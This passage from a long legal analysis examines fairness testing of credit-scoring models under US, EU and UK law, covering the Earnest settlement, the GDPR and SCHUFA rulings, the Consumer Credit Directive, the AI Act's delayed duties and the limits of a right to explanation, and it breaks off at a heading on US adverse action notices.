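The case also covered human decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model on approvals and interest rates, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to agree. Their guidance included a five-page list of factors but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give a better rate to someone who worked at a leading law firm. Some applicants with similar finances received different results.

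The refinancing model that used the Cohort Default Rate began as a simple scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, although the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presented the case as one about AI in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest later designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model could carry forward the underwriters' preferences and the effects of a variable that the lender had already dropped.

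The state alleged that Earnest had never tested whole models or individual inputs for disparate impact. Company policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met fair-lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

The settlement requires Earnest to:

- test its underwriting models and its automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee;
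- keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
- keep records that link each applicant's inputs to the model's prediction, the decision, the price and any later default;
- set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms, with a way for staff to report concerns without reprisal;
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate, the rank of an applicant's school and the automatic refusal of non-citizens without green cards;
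- review its compliance within 180 days, correct any problems and then report to the state each year for three years.

It must also check human underwriting decisions every year, and it may not ask applicants for access to their social media accounts.

The terms are detailed about records, but they do not name a statistical measure for the test, set a limit on the gap between groups or explicitly require Earnest to look for a less discriminatory model. The published allegations do not give the size of the gap that the Cohort Default Rate caused. They also do not discuss whether the variable predicted default well enough to justify its use, or whether a substitute such as the applicant's own income would have worked as well. A court hearing a disparate-impact claim would have had to consider both questions.

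The state relied on its consumer protection statute, chapter 93A, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Its case rested partly on federal law. It alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and therefore also chapter 93A, and the 2026 rule makes that argument harder to defend. But the state also made two allegations that do not depend on Regulation B. It alleged that using the variable was unfair in itself, and that it was unfair to deploy models without reasonable measures against discrimination.

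In *Disparate Impact Lives*, a law-firm note to clients, Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) concluded that lenders should keep testing because states and private claimants could still bring disparate-impact claims. They also noted that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets states enforce ECOA. A state bringing a disparate-impact claim under ECOA now would first have to persuade a court that the law covers effects as well as intent.

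### Other state laws

Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to the National Consumer Law Center, but only some of these laws clearly cover discriminatory effects. The New York State Department of Financial Services has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair-lending law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing statute, but this protection does not apply to car loans.

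New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out how disparate impact works under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to credit, housing and employment, and they address automated decision tools. Lenders operating in the state have a written disparate impact standard to test against, even for products that the Fair Housing Act does not cover.

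California's Unruh Act, the state's best-known civil rights statute for businesses, prohibits discrimination by "all business establishments". In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), two women challenged a landlord's rule that tenants earn three times the rent, which excluded more women than men. The California Supreme Court held that the Act generally requires intentional discrimination. A borrower challenging a similar income rule for a credit card would need another statute or a change to the Act. California's separate housing law does cover unequal effects.

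Colorado took a different approach in 2024, when it passed a general law on high-risk AI that covered lending. As first enacted, the law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. It also treated banks as compliant if their regulators already examined them under equivalent standards. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and proposals to rewrite it continued into 2026, so a lender would be unwise to build a testing programme around the original text.

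State protection therefore depends heavily on where the borrower lives and what kind of loan they want. National lenders may find it simpler to test one model against the strictest state's standard than to run different models in different states. That would preserve some of the old federal standard in practice, but only for lenders that operate in the stricter states and expect enforcement there.

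### Using unfair-practices law instead

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas proposed in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) use its power over unfair business practices against discriminatory AI. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

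The approach is attractive partly because the definition does not include intent. A regulator could also act against the company that built a defective model as well as the lender that used it, and could treat a failure to test as an unfair practice, much as the FTC has treated careless data security. Massachusetts did something similar with Earnest. The minimum-income rule in the earlier example would also fit the definition fairly well, because applicants cannot avoid the rule, a refusal can harm them, and another rule would protect equally well against default.

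But the definition also does not mention protected groups. Every refused applicant suffers roughly the same injury, whatever their race or sex. A regulator can argue that a needless refusal is unfair, but it needs the principle behind discrimination law to explain why it matters that most of the people refused are women. Courts may ask whether Congress meant a general consumer statute to include that principle.

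In 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice across consumer finance. Business groups sued, and a federal judge in Texas set the change aside in 2023, ruling that Congress had not clearly given the agency such broad power. The FTC has its own statute, and in 2022 it included a claim of unfair discrimination in a $3.3 million settlement with Passport, a group of car dealers that it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. That case ended without a ruling on whether discrimination counts as an unfair practice under the FTC's statute.

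The FTC also has no authority over banks, and consumers cannot sue under its statute. Executive Order 14281 covers unfair-practices cases that rely on disparate impact, so neither federal agency is likely to bring a case based on the proposal soon. The proposal has better prospects in the states, where many consumer protection statutes are broad and some allow private claims. Even there, it would work best against a lender that did no testing. It offers less guidance for a lender that tested its model, found a gap and had a plausible reason for keeping it.

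### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

European law explicitly prohibits unequal effects, though only for some traits. Directive 2000/43 prohibits indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin. A lender can defend a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Directive 2004/113 applies the same test to sex. Both directives cover services available to the public, including credit.

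The directives do not cover religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. EU law protects people against discrimination on those grounds at work but not when they apply for a loan. In 2008 the European Commission proposed closing this gap, but every member state must agree and the proposal has stalled. Some countries, including Finland, protect more traits under national law.

In the UK, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers more characteristics. A claimant must show that the lender applies a neutral practice to everyone, that the practice puts or would put people who share the claimant's characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and that the claimant faces or would face that disadvantage too. The lender must then show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

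| Law | Traits protected against unequal effects in lending | Credit covered | Who deals with less harmful alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Fair Housing Act | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, family status | Housing loans | The claimant must show that one exists |
| ECOA under the 2026 Regulation B | None, apart from intentional proxies | All credit | Not applicable |
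| EU Directive 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Credit offered to the public | The lender must show that its practice is necessary |
| EU Directive 2004/113 | Sex | Credit offered to the public | The lender must show that its practice is necessary |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Race, sex, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age from 18 | Credit offered to the public | The lender must show that its practice is proportionate |

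The difference shown in the last column could decide a case about a complex model. An American claimant has to find an alternative that works, which usually requires data that only the lender holds. A European lender has to defend its choice. If a limit on debt payments would control risk just as well as a minimum income requirement, the lender will struggle to show that the income requirement is necessary.

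Under UK law, the claimant also does not have to explain why a practice harms the group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants failed a promotion test at higher rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew the reason. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why. The same reasoning should help an applicant who can show that a machine learning model disadvantages a group but cannot explain how.

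The EU test can also be narrow. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company asked a man applying for a car loan for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, although he was a Danish citizen. The company asked the same of every applicant born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries, but not of his Danish-born partner. The EU's Court of Justice found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth alone did not establish ethnic origin and the practice did not single out any ethnic group for disadvantage.

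Directive 2000/43 also does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so someone challenging Earnest's green-card rule in Europe would have a difficult claim under the directive. UK law would be more favourable to the challenger, because the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, and a rule based on immigration status can put people of some nationalities at a disadvantage.

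The Equality Act's rules on services do not prohibit discrimination based on marriage or civil partnership, whereas ECOA prohibits discrimination based on marital status. If a UK lender did not intend its practice to discriminate, the court must consider other remedies, such as a declaration that the practice is unlawful, before awarding damages.

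## Testing duties in European data-protection, AI and consumer-credit law

Discrimination law in the EU and the UK can make a lender liable for a model's unequal effects, but it does not require the lender to measure them before using the model. Data-protection, AI and consumer-credit law come closer to requiring tests, but no EU rule in these areas that applied in December 2026 expressly required a lender to compare a credit model's results across protected groups. The AI Act will come close to requiring this from December 2027, though it will not cover many existing models.

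| Instrument | Does it require a fairness test? | Who owes the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5 | No, but it makes one prudent | Lender and credit bureau | May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22 and Recital 71 | Not expressly, but the lender or bureau should prevent discriminatory effects | Whoever makes the automated decision | May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 35 | It requires a risk assessment, not a statistical test | Lender and credit bureau | May 2018 |
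| Consumer Credit Directive | No, but it makes one prudent | Lender, under national law | November 20, 2026 |
| AI Act Article 10 | It requires an examination of the data for bias | Provider of the system | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act Article 27 | It requires a risk assessment, not a statistical test | Deployer of the system | December 2, 2027 |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | No | Whoever makes the automated decision | February 2026 |
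| FCA Consumer Duty | It requires firms to monitor differences in customers' outcomes | Lender | July 2023 |

### Fair processing and impact assessments under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner" but does not define fairness. Controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process the data, must also be able to demonstrate that they comply. A lender that has never compared its results across groups would have little evidence to give a regulator that questioned whether its scoring was fair.

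The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, advises controllers to assess their algorithms regularly and correct any biases they find. This advice appears in its guidelines on data protection by design, which treat non-discrimination as part of fairness. The guidelines are not binding, but the authorities that wrote them also investigate complaints.

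Some cases can be decided without statistics. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to change an automated credit assessment that used an upper age limit, because age alone did not indicate whether someone could or would repay. The ombudsman could judge this from the rule itself, but that would be much harder with a model that combined age with hundreds of other inputs.

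Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Such processing includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects. Credit scoring qualifies even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The controller must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the possible risks. A recital explains a law's purpose and can guide its interpretation, but it does not create a duty by itself.

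A lender could write that its model might disadvantage women and that staff will watch for this, without calculating any approval rates. An authority could reasonably object that the lender had named the risk but not assessed it. The objection would be strongest for sex and age, because lenders often record them and the GDPR does not treat them as special category data.

### Automated refusals and Recital 71

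Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on a contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

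According to Recital 71, the controller should also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, reduce the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects. The recital lists effects based on racial or ethnic origin, political opinion, religion or belief, trade union membership, genetic or health status, and sexual orientation. It does not list sex or age, although a European lender can test these characteristics most easily.

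Italy's data-protection authority relied partly on Article 22 of the GDPR in 2021, when it fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million. Among other failings, the company had not taken suitable steps to check the accuracy of the system that ranked its riders or to prevent discriminatory effects. An authority could make the same argument against a lender that refuses applicants automatically. The argument would be a good one, because a lender can hardly show that it prevents discriminatory effects without comparing groups in some way. But Article 22 lets the lender choose the comparison.

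### The SCHUFA judgment

Lenders often buy applicants' credit scores from another company. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender or the scoring company makes the automated decision.

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general account of its method but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

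The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not apply to the bureau and the bank could not provide information about a calculation it had not made.

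For fairness testing, the judgment places responsibility on the company that holds the model and the data behind it. It also strengthens Recital 71, because the Court relied on the recital when it held that a national law authorising automated scoring must include safeguards against errors and discriminatory effects. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's scoring law met that standard. A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), dealt with the explanation an applicant can demand.

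### A score that a human reviews

The Court did not give a numerical test for "draws strongly". Suppose the invented lender with 1,000 applicants buys its scores from a bureau, and loan officers review each of the 300 applications below the cut-off. The officers look only at the score and approve three, so they follow it in 99% of these cases. The lender almost certainly draws strongly on the score.

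Suppose the officers also read payslips and bank statements and approve 60 of the 300. They still agree with the score 80% of the time, but this does not prove that they rely on it, because a careful officer and an accurate score will often reach the same decision independently. The lender could test this by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of files. If they then approved many more applicants, the score would be causing the refusals. If the results hardly changed, the lender would have good evidence that Article 22 did not apply.

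Guidance that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted before the judgment supports this approach. It requires more than a token check: the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. At some banks in the ECB workshops, the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked, which would not meet this standard.

The law is less clear for a bank that calculates its own score. The Court's concern about a gap in legal protection applies less in that case, because the same company holds the model and makes the decision. If the bank's officers really reconsider each case, Article 22 probably does not apply, but Articles 5 and 35 still do.

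Human review may also widen the gap in approval rates. Suppose that 45 of the 60 applicants whom the officers approve are from group A and 15 are from group B. The approval rates rise from 80% to 87.5% for group A and from 55% to about 59% for group B, so the gap grows from 25 points to almost 29. The lender would notice this only if it tested the final decisions as well as the scores. An applicant who asks for human intervention cannot see the pattern from a single file.

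### The proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU had not adopted them by December 2026. National governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council on October 21, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament was due to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and must then negotiate a common text with the Council.

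The Commission wanted to let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the current text, a lender must explain why a less intrusive method would not be enough. The campaign network EDRi objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automated decisions could become the default in credit and human intervention a formality. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reported that the EU's data-protection authorities also thought the change needed clarification.

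The Commission's proposal would probably have little effect on fairness testing. It would keep the right to human intervention, and an increase in fully automated lending would bring more decisions under the Article 22 safeguards.

The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Under that definition, an outside company that tested a lender's model on coded records might have argued that the GDPR did not cover its work. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected the change.

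### The Consumer Credit Directive

Directive 2023/2225 has applied since November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later agreements, but not mortgages.

Article 6 requires member states to ensure that the conditions for obtaining credit do not discriminate against people who live legally in the EU. It covers nationality, place of residence and every ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include race, sex, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. For consumer loans, it therefore largely fills the gap left by the EU's equality directives.

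Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. They need this exception because the Charter's list also includes property, which a lender cannot sensibly ignore when assessing an applicant. Article 6 does not define discrimination or state whether it covers unequal effects. EU courts usually interpret a ban on discrimination to include indirect discrimination, so they will probably interpret Article 6 the same way. If they do, a lender defending a model would need evidence that its criteria predict repayment and some idea of how those criteria affect each group.

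When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets applicants ask for an explanation, express their point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after looking at a bureau score, the applicant can therefore ask for a review without proving how much the officer relied on the score. Article 18 also bars lenders from using special category data or information from social networks in the assessment.

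These rights depend on national law. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* required member states to adopt their laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them a year later. In May 2026 the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody noted that Ireland had not yet published its legislation. In early October the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its credit rules, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026).

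An applicant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private lender. If a country has not passed the law needed to implement the directive, its courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

### The AI Act's duties for credit scoring

Annex III, point 5(b), of the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing trade body Leaseurope, notes the exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The category covers only natural persons, so it excludes models that score companies. Traditional scorecards may also fall outside it.

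The EU AI Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that builds its own credit model is both, while a bank that licenses a model from a software company is usually only the deployer.

Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires the provider to examine the data used to train, validate and test the system for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs. Point (g) requires the provider to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

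Lending is one of those cases. At the invented lender, group B makes up 40% of applicants but only 31% of those approved (220 of 700). If the lender trains its next model only on approved borrowers, group B's share of the data will be smaller than its share of applicants. The model may then predict repayment less accurately for group B, and the lender will have less data for detecting the lower accuracy.

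However, training data with the right share of each group does not guarantee even-handed decisions. A model trained on it could still approve 80% of one group and 55% of the other. A provider that read only Article 10 might conclude that inspecting the data was enough.

Article 9 and Annex IV of the AI Act together amount to a duty to test the model as well as the data. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, using metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and to include signed and dated test reports. Neither provision specifies a metric or a maximum gap between groups, or expressly requires the provider to look for a less discriminatory model.

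The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before use. National financial supervisors will generally enforce the rules against banks. Equality bodies can request documentation from the enforcing authority if they need it for their work. The documentation could help applicants who bring indirect discrimination cases.

Article 27 applies to the deployer. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must assess its effect on fundamental rights, whether the lender is a public body or a private company. The assessment must cover:

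- how the lender will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the lender will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The lender must notify the enforcing authority of the results. It can include relevant parts of its GDPR impact assessment, and in similar cases it can rely on an assessment the provider has already done. However, the provider may have tested the system on a different population. A model that works well for salaried workers across a country may be much less accurate for a lender whose customers are mostly students or recent immigrants.

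The division of duties is less clear if a bank buys only a score from a bureau that runs the system. The bank could argue that it does not use the system under its own authority and so is not a deployer. The bureau would then owe both duties, though the bank would know far more about the applicants and what happens to them. A similar gap concerned the Court in *SCHUFA*.

### The delay to December 2027

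These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force a week earlier moved them to December 2, 2027. That regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also adds Article 4a, which lets more organisations use special category data to look for bias but does not require these additional organisations to do so.

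The rules for existing systems could matter more than the delay. Under the revised Article 111(2), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption covers both providers and deployers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The law firm Orrick interprets the exemption the same way in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and warns that it lasts only until a system is substantially modified.

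A bank that starts using a new credit model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged will not have to carry out the Article 10 examination or the Article 27 assessment, even in 2030. A competitor that starts using its own identical model a month later will have to carry out both.

The exemption may also cover lenders that adopt an old system later. According to the regulation's recitals, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a particular type and model reached the EU market. A software company that sold a scoring system to one bank in 2026 could therefore argue that a bank buying the same version in 2029 is also exempt.

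The AI Act exempts credit models introduced before its deadline until they change significantly, but it does not list the changes that count as significant. Replacing a scorecard with decision trees or adding bank transaction data would probably count, while recalculating the scorecard's weights with the same inputs probably would not. Credit models do not stay the same for long, so the exemption should cover fewer of them over time. However, it gives lenders a reason to introduce models before the deadline and to avoid redesigning them afterwards. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no similar exemption for old models.

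### Automated decisions and outcome monitoring in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Lenders no longer need to show that a solely automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. They can usually rely on another lawful basis, such as their legitimate interests. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on special category data.

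A lender must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles do not mention discriminatory effects, but the fairness principle and the duty to carry out impact assessments still apply.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and the lender must consider how far profiling produced the decision. If an officer routinely follows the score, an applicant could therefore make much the same argument as in *SCHUFA*. UK courts may consider that judgment but need not follow it, because the Court of Justice delivered it after the UK left the EU.

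The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, advises organisations in its guidance on AI to decide at the start of a project how they will reduce bias and discrimination, to document their approach, and to test and monitor the results. It also distinguishes fairness in data protection from compliance with the Equality Act, since a model can satisfy one and breach the other. In June 2025 the ICO committed to updating its guidance on automated decisions and producing a statutory code on AI.

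The FCA's Consumer Duty comes closest to requiring a routine fairness test. Since July 2023, lenders have had to monitor the outcomes their retail customers receive and identify whether any group does worse than another. Under the FCA's guidance, these groups include customers who share protected characteristics. A lender that finds worse outcomes has to investigate and take appropriate action, but the Duty does not require equal results or prescribe a statistical measure. The FCA has said it does not plan to write separate rules for AI and will rely on existing ones such as the Duty.

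The Duty works best for people who have already borrowed, because the lender can compare their interest rates, arrears and complaints. A lender that monitors only its current customers will miss the applicants its model refused, who are the group that a biased approval model harms most. Customers also cannot sue for a breach of the Duty, so it has force only if the FCA asks lenders for their results or the Financial Ombudsman Service considers the Duty when deciding a complaint.

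## Whether a right to an explanation exposes unfair lending

Applicants who suspect discrimination usually start by asking why the lender refused them. European data-protection law and US credit law both give applicants some right to an answer, but lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how useful the answer is. The European debate grew quickly after Goodman and Flaxman's short conference paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), found such a right in the GDPR and attracted wide press coverage.

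Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, and Michael Veale, a researcher on machine learning and public policy, replied in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The GDPR right is narrow and uncertain.
2. For some models, nobody can give an explanation that is both useful and faithful to the model.
3. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation.
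4. Discrimination shows in how a system treats groups, which an explanation of one person's result cannot reveal.

In "Slave to the Algorithm?" (2017), Edwards and Veale conclude that a right to an explanation is unlikely to be a complete remedy and may create a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem protected but gain little. They accept that an explanation can help someone overturn a mistaken refusal of credit.

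### What the GDPR right covers

The text of the GDPR gave Edwards and Veale good reason for doubt. Article 22, on solely automated decisions, lists several safeguards, but an explanation is mentioned only in Recital 71, which is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Scholars disagreed about whether this meant the reasons for one person's result or only a general description of the system. Recital 63 also protects trade secrets. The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR had a similar right with a similar exception, and Edwards and Veale thought the exception probably explained why people had used the right so little.

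The EU's data-protection authorities published draft guidance in October 2017. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions*, found that it only partly clarified the right to an explanation and perhaps added some confusion. The draft was bolder on bias and effects on groups, where the authorities sometimes seemed to be making new rules rather than interpreting existing ones. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it recommended "algorithmic auditing", which involves testing the algorithm itself. Because an audit can compare results across groups, this recommendation offered more help against discrimination than the draft's passages on explanations.

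Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the right in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps a person exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. A person cannot contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it, so in their view the GDPR requires an explanation whether or not it uses the word.

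The EU's Court of Justice took much the same view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The bureau told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received meaningful information, but the bureau gave her no further information and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

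The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard.

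A company can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

The judgment resolves the earlier doubt about whether the right exists. The right is still narrow because it covers only decisions that are solely automated, although *SCHUFA* brings many credit bureau scores into that category. If a loan officer refuses an application, the applicant can often use Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 86 of the AI Act will also let people ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision, but this will matter for lending only once the high-risk rules apply.

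In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert listed date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the score. If a score uses sex, an honest explanation will reveal this, and the applicant may then have a claim for direct discrimination, like the Finnish man whose score depended on his sex and language.

The expert also wanted the bureau to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's own, which would have let her check whether the bureau's account was accurate. Under the judgment, an authority or court would have to weigh her interest in seeing those scores against other people's privacy. The scores could also be used to compare groups, but only if the bureau disclosed each person's group alongside their score, which the judgment does not require.

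### Explaining a model and explaining one person's result

Edwards and Veale distinguish model-centric from subject-centric explanations. A model-centric explanation describes the system as a whole and is the same for everyone. It can cover the model's purpose, its training data, the inputs that generally matter most, its accuracy for particular subgroups and the checks its developers made for undesirable behaviour.

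A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data. It can tell a refused applicant:

- what change in their data would have produced a different result;
- which past borrowers in the training data most resemble them;
- what kinds of people received similar treatment;
- how confident the model is, and whether it makes more mistakes about people like them.

Edwards and Veale think subject-centric explanations are more promising for individuals, and they are surely right about someone who wants to know how to get a loan next year. But a model-centric explanation that includes approval and error rates for each group would be far more useful for exposing discrimination. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not clearly entitle anyone to those rates, because the Court was concerned with helping an individual understand and contest a particular result.

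Some models are hard to explain in either way. Edwards and Veale cite LinkedIn's claim to hold more than 100,000 variables on each user, many of which may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Explanation software often handles a complicated model by fitting a simpler one around the case in question, and the simplification works worst for unusual people. Those people may also be the most likely to receive a strange result and ask about it, though Edwards and Veale acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence for this.

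The difficulty is smaller in ordinary lending than on a social network. Most credit models use inputs that applicants can understand, such as income and missed payments. An analyst can also study a model by submitting many applications and watching how the results change. This doesn't require seeing the model's internal workings, which reduces the conflict with trade secrets.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a simpler method, in which the lender tells the applicant what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 12% refuses someone whose estimated risk is 13%, and the estimate would have been 12% if they had owed $3,000 less. The applicant can understand and act on that fact without knowing anything about decision trees. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court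 of Justice said that information of this kind could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

However, a single decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to report. The same applicant might also have been approved if they had applied from a different phone. If the phone is a proxy for sex, the lender can mention the $3,000 and leave out the phone without saying anything false.

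Counterfactuals are much better at exposing unfairness when a model uses the protected characteristic itself. Wachter and colleagues tested a model that predicted law students' grades, and for some Black students the changes that would have raised the predicted grade included being white. But they acknowledged that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. On that point they agree with Edwards and Veale.

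### Whether applicants can use what they learn

Edwards and Veale compare explanations to privacy policies, which people consent to without reading. That consent mainly protects the company. Their follow-up paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), adds that ordinary people rarely use their right to ask organisations for the data held about them. Those who use it effectively are mostly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its data.

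The Austrian case supports them. The woman had a regulator's order in her favour and a final court ruling from 2019, yet in February 2025 the courts were still working out what the bureau had to tell her about a contract worth €10 a month. Few people would persist for so long. But her persistence produced a rule that every later applicant in the EU can cite, so a right can do some good even if hardly anyone takes it to court.

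Applicants now need less expertise to use a right to an explanation, because a chatbot can draft the request and help them understand the reply. They still can't learn from the chatbot how the lender treated other applicants.

### A true reason for every refused applicant

Suppose the invented lender with 1,000 applicants refuses anyone whose debt payments are too high, anyone with a recent missed payment and anyone who has lived at their current address for less than two years. Each refused applicant fails exactly one of these rules, and the lender truthfully tells them which.

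| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Refused: debt payments too high | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Refused: recent missed payment | 36 (6%) | 24 (6%) |
| Refused: under two years at address | 24 (4%) | 116 (29%) |
| Approved | 480 (80%) | 220 (55%) |

The address rule causes the whole gap. Without it, the lender would approve 84% of each group. Yet the 140 people who fail this rule all receive the same accurate letter. A counterfactual explanation would also be accurate, since each of them would have received the loan if they had lived at the same address for two years. A member of group B who reads the letter learns nothing about the other 139 people, or about the 700 whom the lender approved.

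A consumer organization could learn more by collecting letters. If it had all 300 and knew each recipient's group, it would see that the address rule accounted for 64% of refusals in group B and 20% in group A. This would be good reason for suspicion, but the organization would still need the number of applicants in each group to calculate approval rates, and repayment data to judge whether the rule was justified. The lender might not know who belonged to which group, a problem that Veale and Reuben Binns examined in separate work.

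The letters do have some value as evidence. In the United States, a disparate-impact claimant has to point to a policy, and 116 letters about the same rule would identify it. But with a model built from hundreds of decision trees, the stated reasons could vary from person to person even when one combination of inputs caused most of the gap.

In the Apple Card case, too, the bank could give reasons for each decision. New York's regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants to find out whether the bank discriminated against women in general.

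### Adverse action notices in the United States

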